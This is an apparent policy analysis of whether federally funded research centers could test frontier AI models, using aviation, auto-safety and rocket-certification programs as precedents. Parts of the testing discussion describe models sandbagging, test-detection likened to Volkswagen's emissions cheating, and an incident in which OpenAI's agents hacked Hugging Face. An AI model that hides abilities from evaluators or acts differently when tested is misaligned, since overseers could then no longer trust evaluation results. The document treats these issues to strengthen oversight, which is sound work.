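The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the aviation industry started Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) in 2007. The program pools airlines' private safety records so that analysts can find dangerous patterns before they cause a crash. The FAA selected MITRE, which operates the FAA's FFRDC, to develop and maintain the system.

Airlines contribute two main kinds of confidential data. The first is digital data from aircraft recorders, which shows how crews flew. The second is reports in which employees describe their own safety violations, under a program that protects them from legal or disciplinary action. By January 2013, ASIAS could draw on more than 136,000 of these reports and on recorder data from over 9 million flights, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's audit *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System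 Shows Progress* (2013).

The auditors counted 11 original member airlines, while ASIAS's own history mentions seven that signed up in 2007. By 2013 the program had 44 member airlines, which accounted for 95 percent of commercial airline operations. ASIAS now lists 45 airlines and 161 smaller operators.

Several protections made this possible:

- Airlines remove the names of the crew and the company before they send anything.
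- Each participant signs a memorandum with MITRE on how MITRE may collect, store, use and release the data.
- An executive board approved every analysis. Its members came from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and labor organizations. (Since 2024 ASIAS has been part of a wider government and industry safety team, which now has the job of safeguarding participants' trust.)
- Under the guiding principles published by ASIAS, nobody may use the information punitively, and each company still owns what it submits.

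The FFRDC rules made MITRE a neutral party, so an airline could give it records without worrying that MITRE's center would use them to compete with the airline. ASIAS also says on its website that MITRE has no "actual or perceived conflict of interest" in the data. This is the program's own publicity, but the claim is believable because MITRE doesn't fly passengers or sell aircraft.

But an airline probably worries less about MITRE than about its regulator, the FAA. The FFRDC rules don't help with this and could even hurt, because a center must fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, which here is the FAA. The airlines needed separate terms to limit the FAA's access to their data. In 2013 the FAA had only about 70 accounts for the confidential data, mainly for the program's managers and members of its safety committees, and most FAA inspectors never saw any of it.

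That restriction can hinder oversight. Of the inspectors and analysts who had heard of ASIAS, 74 percent told the auditors that seeing national trends would improve their oversight of airlines. The FAA planned to start sharing trends by December 2010 but postponed this until December 2015. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found that inspectors still didn't have access to national trend information that could help them. Even the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which independently investigates crashes, got the data only through an agreement with the FAA, the operators and the unions, according to AOPA's *Airlines, FAA share safety data with NTSB*.

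There is less evidence about how secure the data are. NBAA (2017), a business aviation trade association, told its members that MITRE's role "gives peace of mind" to operators with privacy concerns, but it was encouraging them to join. The 2013 auditors found no deficiencies in how the FAA approved access, but that review didn't cover MITRE's own security. The best sign of trust is that the airlines flying nearly all commercial flights chose to join.

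Only six of the 11 original members were still members in 2013. Mergers are a more likely explanation than dissatisfaction. Between 2013 and 2020, the number of member airlines fell from 44 to 41, while their share of operations rose to 99 percent.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The NTSB's chairwoman told Congress that there had been much evidence of the danger before the crash (Homendy 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). From October 2021 to December 2024, airplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month.

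ASIAS had access to those measurements but didn't actively monitor them. PSA, the airline involved, belonged to ASIAS but couldn't see them. The Army didn't participate. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a slide deck by Price (2026), says that ASIAS gave investigators their first estimates of the close encounters after the crash. Later estimates conflicted with those, partly because nobody had agreed on what counted as a close encounter.

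The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* attributes the crash mainly to the FAA, which had put a helicopter route close to a runway approach and ignored recommendations to reduce the risk. It lists the "absence of effective data sharing and analysis" only as a contributing factor, so it would be unfair to blame ASIAS for the crash. ASIAS has also prevented some dangers. In 2022, its analysis of collision risk at Denver's airport led the FAA to adopt a new approach path there, though an FAA and industry team was already looking into the problem and wanted the analysis.

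An AI testing center could have the same weakness. It might satisfy developers by keeping all their secrets, yet fail the public because nobody with the authority to order an analysis asked for one, even though its test logs contained signs of a dangerous ability.

### Carmakers' crash-avoidance data

In 2018 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the car industry adapted the ASIAS model for the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which MITRE also runs. Six carmakers joined the first phase, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS)* (2020). MITRE's *Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety* (2025) lists 11 as of June 2025, which together have nearly 80 percent of the US market but don't include Tesla.

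The carmakers tell MITRE which driver-assistance features each of their vehicles has. For a study finished in January 2025, they supplied this information for 98 million vehicles, and MITRE matched it with police reports on about 21 million crashes in 16 states. The study found that automatic emergency braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49 percent. Neither side could easily have done this alone, because the companies knew what equipment was in the cars and the government had the crash reports.

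The terms are generous to the companies. The Transportation Department pays for everything, and a carmaker can leave whenever it likes, according to NHTSA's *PARTS*. NHTSA and each carmaker have one vote each, and every decision or action requires unanimous agreement, so each effectively has a veto. The department sees only combined results, while each company also gets a private comparison of its own vehicles with the average.

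The FFRDC rules played a smaller role in PARTS than in ASIAS. NHTSA describes MITRE as a nonprofit that operates FFRDCs and also has an independent research program, but does not place PARTS in either. If MITRE does the work outside its FFRDCs, the FFRDC rules don't cover it, and MITRE's (2025) assurance that nobody will use the data for competitive advantage would rest on the partnership's own terms. Operating FFRDCs presumably still helped MITRE's reputation, and the success of ASIAS helped more.

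Membership has grown from six to 11, which suggests that the carmakers are satisfied. But they risk little by sharing this data. A rival can buy a car to find out which safety features it has, and the data describe vehicles already on the road. The published results are averages, so they don't reveal any one carmaker's poor results.

### Rocket designs and the Aerospace Corporation

Companies that build rockets and satellites for the military have to reveal much more, and they have less choice about it. The Aerospace Corporation, a California nonprofit, runs an FFRDC that gives the military technical advice on its space programs. The Air Force's standard terms on working with Aerospace, in the 2019 version that Lockheed Martin passes on to its suppliers, apply to every purchase order and subcontract in the programs concerned. Under these terms, a contractor "agrees to cooperate" by giving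 Aerospace access to information such as design analyses and test results. Aerospace then sends the government's program manager an "independent technical assessment," which may lead the manager to redirect the contractor's work (Lockheed Martin, 2017).

FFRDC status matters more here than in the other two programs. Companies that bid against one another must open their designs to the same reviewer, and the competition ban keeps that reviewer from bidding against them or using what it sees to build a rival product. It would be hard to ask Boeing to show its designs to an engineering firm that hoped to win Boeing's next contract. Still, the contract forces the company to cooperate, and a company that distrusts Aerospace can only refuse by giving up the military's business.

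The certification of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket shows how badly a review can go even if nobody leaks a secret. Until 2011 the Air Force relied only on United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, for its larger launches. Then its Space and Missile Systems Center, the office that Aerospace supports under the contract terms above, wrote a guide for certifying newcomers. The center's own officials decide whether to certify a rocket, so the episode is better evidence about government reviews of secret designs than about Aerospace in particular.

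The guide let companies choose what kind of evidence to provide, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force's Certification of Space Launch Vehicles* (2020). A company could rely mostly on its flight record, with 14 successful launches in a row, or it could fly as few as two launches and let the Air Force examine its design, testing and manufacturing in depth. The Air Force protected the companies' intellectual property through cooperative research agreements, and SpaceX signed one in June 2013.

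The Air Force had promised to certify Falcon 9 by the end of 2014. In January 2015 its secretary, Deborah Lee James, told SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, that it would need another six months. The delay effectively ended SpaceX's chance at a launch contract worth more than $100 million, SpaceNews reported.

James asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, which operates FFRDCs, to assemble an independent panel. Larry Welch, a retired general who had once led the Air Force, headed it. The panel reported in March that the Air Force had treated certification as a kind of design review and pressed SpaceX to make dozens of changes to its rocket, processes and organization. About 400 items were still open. SpaceX had expected its successful flights to be enough evidence and had been slow to accept how much data the Air Force wanted. It eventually had little choice but to give in. The panel warned that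 this could be "the worst of all worlds," because the government might lose the benefits of buying a commercial rocket.

The panel thought certification should be a declaration of confidence in the company and shouldn't have to wait until every issue was closed. The two sides agreed to revise their agreement, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Panel Completes First Phase of Space Launch Review*, and the Air Force certified Falcon 9 in May. According to Via Satellite's *IDA Finishes Review of Air Force's Launch Vehicle Certification Procedure* (2015), a second phase of the review recommended a four-phase approach that begins with deciding whether a company is eligible. The Space and Missile Systems Center later wrote the panel's recommendations into its procedures.

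SpaceX complained about delay, interference and unequal treatment, not about leaks. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, told Congress that the requirements "vastly exceed" those that United Launch Alliance's rockets had to meet in 1998. Outsiders couldn't easily judge the dispute because the Air Force and SpaceX both declined to release even a redacted copy of their agreement.

On June 28, 2015, about a month after the certification, a Falcon 9 carrying cargo to the International Space Station failed in flight. The same version had flown successfully 13 times, according to NASA (2018). The failure didn't prove the certification wrong. The Air Force required a design reliability of 98 percent, and a rocket that met that standard exactly would still have about a one-in-four chance of at least one failure in 14 launches. Similarly, if a center cleared an AI model and somebody later used it in an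 attack, the public could learn little from that one attack about whether the test had been sound, unless the center had published how confident it was.

Other companies went through the process anyway. By the end of 2019, United Launch Alliance, Northrop Grumman and Blue Origin were all seeking certification for new rockets. The inspector general found that officials had generally followed the guide for all of them, though he worried that late data from companies would leave too little time for independent checks. The companies wanted the launches, so their participation doesn't show that they trusted their reviewers.

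### Where frontier AI differs

Setting the precedents beside Liu's plan, under which Defense Department centers would test models for the NSA, makes it clear how much more that plan would ask of companies:

| | ASIAS | PARTS | Launch certification | Liu's plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the company provides | flight data and employees' reports, without names | lists of each vehicle's safety features | designs, test data and flight records | access to an unreleased model |
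| Who sees results for that company | the company | the company | the Air Force | the Defense Department, including the NSA |
| What a bad result can cost it | little, since findings cover the whole industry | little, since findings are averages | a government contract | a delayed release |
| Main reason to take part | safer flying, with a promise of no punishment | free research | military business | goodwill, and perhaps fear of something stricter |

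Reporting only averages, the protection that airlines and carmakers value most, would protect frontier AI developers less well because there are so few of them. Suppose three developers submit models and the center reports that, on average, they broke into 50 of 100 test systems. A developer whose own model broke into 20 can work out that its two rivals averaged 65. If there were only two developers, it would know its rival's exact score. A governing board modeled on the one at PARTS would also be awkward, because any developer could veto a study that might embarrass it or help a competitor.

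Airlines also have more shared interests than AI developers do. A crash frightens every airline's passengers, so each airline benefits when another fixes a hazard. AI developers have some of the same incentive, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict rules for all of them. But a developer also gains customers when a rival's model is delayed for a month.

**Most of an AI model's value is in one file, its weights.** A thief who stole a few thousand flight records from ASIAS would learn how some unnamed crews flew. Stolen rocket designs would be far more valuable, but the thief would still need factories, engineers and years of work to launch anything. Stolen model weights are useful as soon as the thief has enough computers to run them. Removing names wouldn't protect the weights, because the model itself is the secret. The success of ASIAS is therefore weak evidence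 that companies would trust MITRE with weights. It suggests that companies will trust MITRE with data that few thieves would take great risks to get. They would find it much harder to share a file that foreign intelligence services would very much like to have.

**A test can delay a release**, and no contract could remove this difference between AI testing and these arrangements. ASIAS works because its participants agreed that nobody would use the data for punishment, and the FAA accepted that its inspectors wouldn't see most of it. A promise like that would defeat the purpose of testing a model before release, because the NSA's director needs the result for a particular model, with its developer's name attached, to decide whether to designate it.

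In this respect AI testing is closest to rocket certification, but the government has less to bargain with. SpaceX accepted a process it disliked because it badly wanted the military as a customer. Frontier developers sell mostly to private businesses and the public, so many could survive losing their federal contracts. The government could still make testing a condition of those contracts, which would probably bring in most of the large developers. It would then have their cooperation, as the Air Force had SpaceX's, but not necessarily their trust. A reluctant developer can hand over only what the contract lists, and testers looking for unexpected abilities depend on the developer's help more than rocket engineers do.

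The aviation model seems better suited to collecting reports of accidents and near misses. After an incident like the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, developers could tell a center what their own agents had done in similar situations, without handing over any weights. The center could look for common causes and warn everyone. There are so few developers that readers might guess which company was involved even with names removed, so a promise not to punish companies would matter more than anonymity. The center should also be required to regularly review everything it holds and to tell any company that could reduce a danger it finds, a rule ASIAS lacked before the Washington collision.

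The Falcon 9 dispute offers more practical lessons for tests before release. The developer and the sponsor should agree beforehand on what the tester will examine and whether an open question is enough to hold up a result. The tester should report on the model and leave its redesign to the developer. The agreement should be public, with the secrets removed, so that outsiders can tell who is right when the two sides disagree about it.

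## What testers need from model weights, and whether a center could keep them safe

The argument's fifth premise is that a center can keep model weights physically and digitally secure. The FAR's rules on the centers, in section 35.017, don't guarantee this because they set no standard for guarding the data that centers receive. How much this gap matters depends on how often a center would need to have the weights.

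### What testers learn at each level of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access to a model:

- **Black-box access** lets testers send requests to the model and read its answers. Testers may get more than customers do, such as the model's written reasoning, a version without training to refuse harmful requests, and the ability to turn off the filters that screen requests and answers.
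- **Gray-box access** adds a limited view inside the model. Testers might see the probability that the model gives to each possible next piece of text, or train the model further on their own data.
- **White-box access** lets testers inspect and change the model's internal calculations as it works. They can also examine its safety filters separately and control exactly how further training changes it.

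Suppose a developer's new model fails in all 100 attempts to break into a mock water utility. It may lack the skill, be refusing to use it, or be hiding it, which researchers call sandbagging.

Testers with black-box access would read the model's reasoning and repeat the test on the version that doesn't refuse. If that version succeeds, the safeguards were the only obstacle. If it fails too, the testers still can't tell whether a better-worded request would have worked. To allow these tests, the developer has to expose the model's raw reasoning and give the testers access to a version that a dishonest tester could use in a real attack.

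Gray-box access would help if the model has the skill but rarely shows it. If the break-in depends on three hard steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten, it would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. Testers who ran 100 attempts would see no success about 90 percent of the time, but an attacker who made 10,000 would expect about ten break-ins. Testers who already know the solution could use the model's probabilities to estimate its chance of success without running thousands of attempts. They could also train it on hacking exercises to see whether the skill emerges quickly. But the probabilities can reveal the model's size and details of its design, and a criminal with a copy of the model could use the testers' training recipe to bring out the same skill.

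With white-box access, testers could look for internal signs that the model has recognized the weakness and is holding back, and could alter its internal calculations to see whether the skill appears. The developer would expose the most at this level, because a tester who collected enough of this information might reconstruct parts of the model or, in the worst case, its weights.

The evidence for white-box testing comes mostly from models whose weights are already public, where it has uncovered dangerous abilities that question-and-answer testing missed. Charnock and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried it on a closed model. There is no obvious reason why it would work worse on one, but nobody has measured how much it would add for a frontier model.

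The three levels also come with different amounts of time and information. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, gray-box access for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, and white-box access when a decision about releasing the model depends on the result. For white-box access, they recommend more than 20 business days of testing, along with detailed information about the training data and the developer's own test results. Liu's plan belongs in this group, since a designation can delay a release. Liu planned around a 30-day limit, or about 21 business days, which leaves almost no time to repeat a test that went wrong. Current practice allows even less time, since outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

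### When a center needs its own copy

Testers can have white-box access without having a copy of the weights. A developer can provide an interface that returns the model's internal calculations while the weights stay on its own servers, or it can invite the testers to its offices. A center would need its own copy only if it couldn't trust the developer's computers or wasn't allowed to use them.

One possible reason for distrust is that the developer might submit a well-behaved version of its model and sell a different one. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that developers have a commercial incentive to do this. A copy of the weights wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because the center would still have to confirm that customers were getting the same model. A unique label for each version, which need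 not reveal anything about the model, would be a first step.

The better reason for testers to have the weights is to keep their questions secret. A developer that runs the test on its own servers can record the questions and might train its next model on them, even by accident. The developer would also know when a test was under way. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected government emissions tests and behaved differently during them. Some developers promise not to keep evaluators' data, but evaluators have no clear way to check.

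Bucknall and colleagues call this a *mutual privacy problem*. A privacy problem exists when one side needs to know something the other wants to hide, and it is mutual when this happens in both directions. In AI testing, the evaluator may need to see the model's internal workings, which the developer wants to hide. The developer wants proof that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and the simplest way to get it is to watch the test, which reveals the questions the evaluator wants to hide.

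Keeping test methods secret from the developer has a drawback, because the developer knows its model best. After one outside evaluation, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that giving testers better access and information would bring much of the same benefit without making them depend on the developer. That seems right for a test that decides whether a company can release its product on time.

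The four main arrangements divide the risks differently:

| Arrangement | Where the weights are | Main risk to the developer | Main weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's interface | on the developer's servers | testers learn design details and ways around safeguards | the developer can record the questions |
| Developer's premises | in the developer's building | testers leave with what they have learned | the developer controls the computers and can watch |
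| Government custody | at the center | someone steals the second copy | the center may lack the computers or know-how to run the model well |
| Secure enclave | encrypted on a sealed-off computer | a flaw in the chips or software | testers see little beyond the agreed results |

Liu's plan almost requires the center to hold the weights, although the memo mentions only "access." The benchmarks are classified, so the center can't send them to an ordinary commercial server. The center must also test the model in an isolated computing environment, and a truly isolated computer can't reach the developer's interface over the internet. The developer would have to bring the weights to the center or build a classified facility where the center's staff could work. A Commerce Department laboratory that tested commercial models with unclassified questions could usually work through the developer's interface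 or visit the developer.

Bucknall and colleagues also suggest using a neutral intermediary that sees both sides' secrets and gives each side only what it needs. An FFRDC seems well suited to this role, but under Liu's plan the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would sponsor the center, so a developer might doubt its neutrality.

### Hiding the model and the questions from each other

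A newer method reduces the need for a trusted intermediary. In a trial reported in November 2026, Google let outside organizations test one of its proprietary models without seeing its weights or revealing their questions to Google. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes the trial as the first use of the technique to protect both one organization's frontier-class model and another's private benchmark.

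The trial used a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in its memory. The test worked in five steps:

1. One side rents the computer and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to shut the enclave down but no other special power.
2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of all the software it is running, using secret numbers that the manufacturer built into it. Each side checks the fingerprint against software it has already inspected.
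3. The developer sends in the weights, and the tester sends in the questions. Both travel in encrypted form.
4. The enclave runs the test using only code that both sides have approved. Either side may hide parts of its own code if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
5. The tester receives summary results, and the enclave shuts down.

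The evaluators used this method to run a private set of safety questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium, on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Singapore's AI safety institute ran another set of questions about harmful content in Singapore's context. Trask and colleagues report that computing speed fell by less than 5 percent. This was a large step forward from the previous trial, in 2024, which used just five questions and GPT-2, an old public model.

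The trial leaves several problems for a center to solve. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a small model that Google designed to be cheap, and the largest models need many chips working together. The test also used fixed questions, whereas in a serious hacking test the model acts over many steps while the testers change their approach. Google owned the model and also hosted the test on its cloud service, although the evaluators were trying to hide their questions from Google. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave stays private unless the host and the chip manufacturer collude, or someone obtains the chip's secrets.

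A center could improve on this by hosting the enclave itself, but then the developer would have to trust the center not to tamper with the machine. In October 2025, university researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract the secret keys from Intel and AMD chips with equipment costing less than $1,000. An enclave in a center's building would therefore protect a developer well against careless staff and remote hackers, but less well against an expert insider with time alone with the machine.

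### What auditors would have to do

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of private auditors for frontier AI companies, with security as one of several requirements. Auditors would get deep access to secret information, but only some team members would see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. If material was too sensitive even for that, an AI system could summarize it for the auditors.

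To protect their independence, auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and accept standard terms, so that a company couldn't shop for a friendly auditor. People moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting their new jobs. An outside body would accredit auditors and could revoke the accreditation.

An FFRDC would meet some of these requirements better than a private auditor. Its sponsor pays it, so it would not depend financially on the company it examines. Brundage and colleagues consider such dependence an urgent problem. But the FAR doesn't require a center to make public disclosures, impose a waiting period on staff or have an outside accreditor.

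Brundage and colleagues also rank audits by how much confidence they justify. The lowest of their four levels typically takes a few weeks to a few months and relies mainly on black-box access. The second takes at least several months, with gray-box access and interviews across the company. The third takes years, with white-box access, and the fourth is designed to catch a company that is actively deceiving its auditors. As of January 2026, the top two levels were not yet feasible.

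By this scale, a center that tested a model within 30 days would offer limited assurance even if it had the weights, because more access can't fully make up for a short test. The center would also test only one model, while a developer has many, including research versions with fewer safeguards that only its staff use. A verdict that the submitted model "does not exceed threshold" would not cover those.

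### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

A frontier developer has already given its weights to an FFRDC. In May 2025, OpenAI representatives and armed guards brought the weights of the company's o3 reasoning model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The laboratory installed the model on Venado, a supercomputer.

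The laboratory wanted the model for research. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) listed uses from treating disease to protecting the power grid. It also covered nuclear security work, for which the company promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its researchers with security clearances. By late August, Venado was on a classified network, where scientists could use o3 to study problems such as how plutonium ages (Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025)).

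Gary Grider, who runs the laboratory's high-performance computing, told Vox he was surprised by how quickly people came to depend on the tool. Scientists use it from their desktop computers like any other chatbot. The move to the classified network cut off some unclassified projects, which is one reason Los Alamos is getting two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision. In April 2026, Vox reported that they would debut that summer. In July the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, said that a first server would arrive over the summer for testing. NNSA (2026) expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028.

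The installation shows that a leading developer will accept government custody on some terms. It's weaker evidence that a developer would hand over an unreleased model for testing. OpenAI had released o3 to customers the month before, so rivals could already study its answers, and a thief would have gained less than from a secret model. OpenAI also had a good commercial reason to agree, because the laboratory was a prestigious user and couldn't delay a launch. In a pre-release test, the developer would take a larger risk and might get a bad report.

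The public announcements from OpenAI and Los Alamos also omit the terms that another developer would most want to copy: who at the laboratory can access the weights, whether anyone may inspect or alter them, and when the laboratory must destroy them. Weights on a classified network are safer from most hackers but harder for the developer to monitor.

### How good the protection would be

No government standard specifies how a center should guard a company's model. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies and the Energy Department's laboratories set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, based on the department's categories for nuclear hazards.

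The best-known scale for weights comes from RAND, in a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues called *Securing AI Model Weights*. It defines five levels by the attackers that a developer's defenses should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs |
| 2 | professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | ordinary operations by the most capable states' hackers |
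| 5 | those states' highest-priority operations |

RAND expected the top security level to take years to reach and to require help from national security agencies. Some FFRDCs have protections that a company would struggle to build alone, such as cleared staff, armed guards and networks with no connection to the internet. Vox found that Los Alamos keeps some of its most sensitive nuclear data on magnetic tapes that aren't connected to any network. But FFRDC status doesn't certify that a center meets any of RAND's levels, and a facility built for classified documents may not have enough computing power to run a frontier model.

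A company's weights don't become classified just because a center has them, so the center could store them on its ordinary research network, where they would have much weaker protection than classified data. In April 2024 MITRE, which runs one of the four candidates, disclosed that hackers working for a foreign state had broken into an unclassified network it used for research and prototyping. The hackers used two previously unknown flaws in a commercial remote-access product. MITRE found no sign that they had reached its main corporate network. A developer would want the center's contract to specify which network may hold the weights.

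Isolation does little against people who already have access, as several incidents at Los Alamos show. In the 1990s a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee, copied nuclear weapons codes from a secure computer system to an unsecured one and then onto portable tapes. Lee pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling national defense information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. They never proved that Lee had given anything to a foreign country, but some of the tapes were never found. Also in 2000, two hard drives of nuclear weapons data went missing from a vault and were later found behind a copying machine. In 2006 police on a drug call found classified documents from the laboratory in the home of a contractor's employee, some of them on portable drives.

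These cases are about two decades old, and the laboratory has had time to improve. They still matter for model weights because in each one somebody took data from where it belonged on something small enough to carry. A frontier model's weights now fit on a few portable drives, and o3's were brought into Los Alamos in briefcases.

At least two frontier AI companies have also had research secrets stolen, and Brundage and colleagues think many similar thefts have never become public. A classified facility might well guard weights better than their developer, which has to keep its models connected to millions of customers.

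But the developer would keep its own copy, so even a center with better security would add some risk. Suppose a thief has a 5 percent chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer and a 1 percent chance of stealing them from the center. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy leaks is about 6 percent a year. RAND's report accordingly recommends keeping few copies and letting few people near them.

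A center can reduce the added risk by keeping the weights for weeks instead of years, since a test needs them only while it is running. It could also require two people to be present whenever anyone handles the drives or the computer. Proving afterward that no copy remains is harder, so the developer would usually have to take the center's word for it. An enclave would help with this even in a classified building, because the temporary key that protects its memory disappears when it shuts down. If the weights never left the enclave in readable form, the center would have no usable copy.
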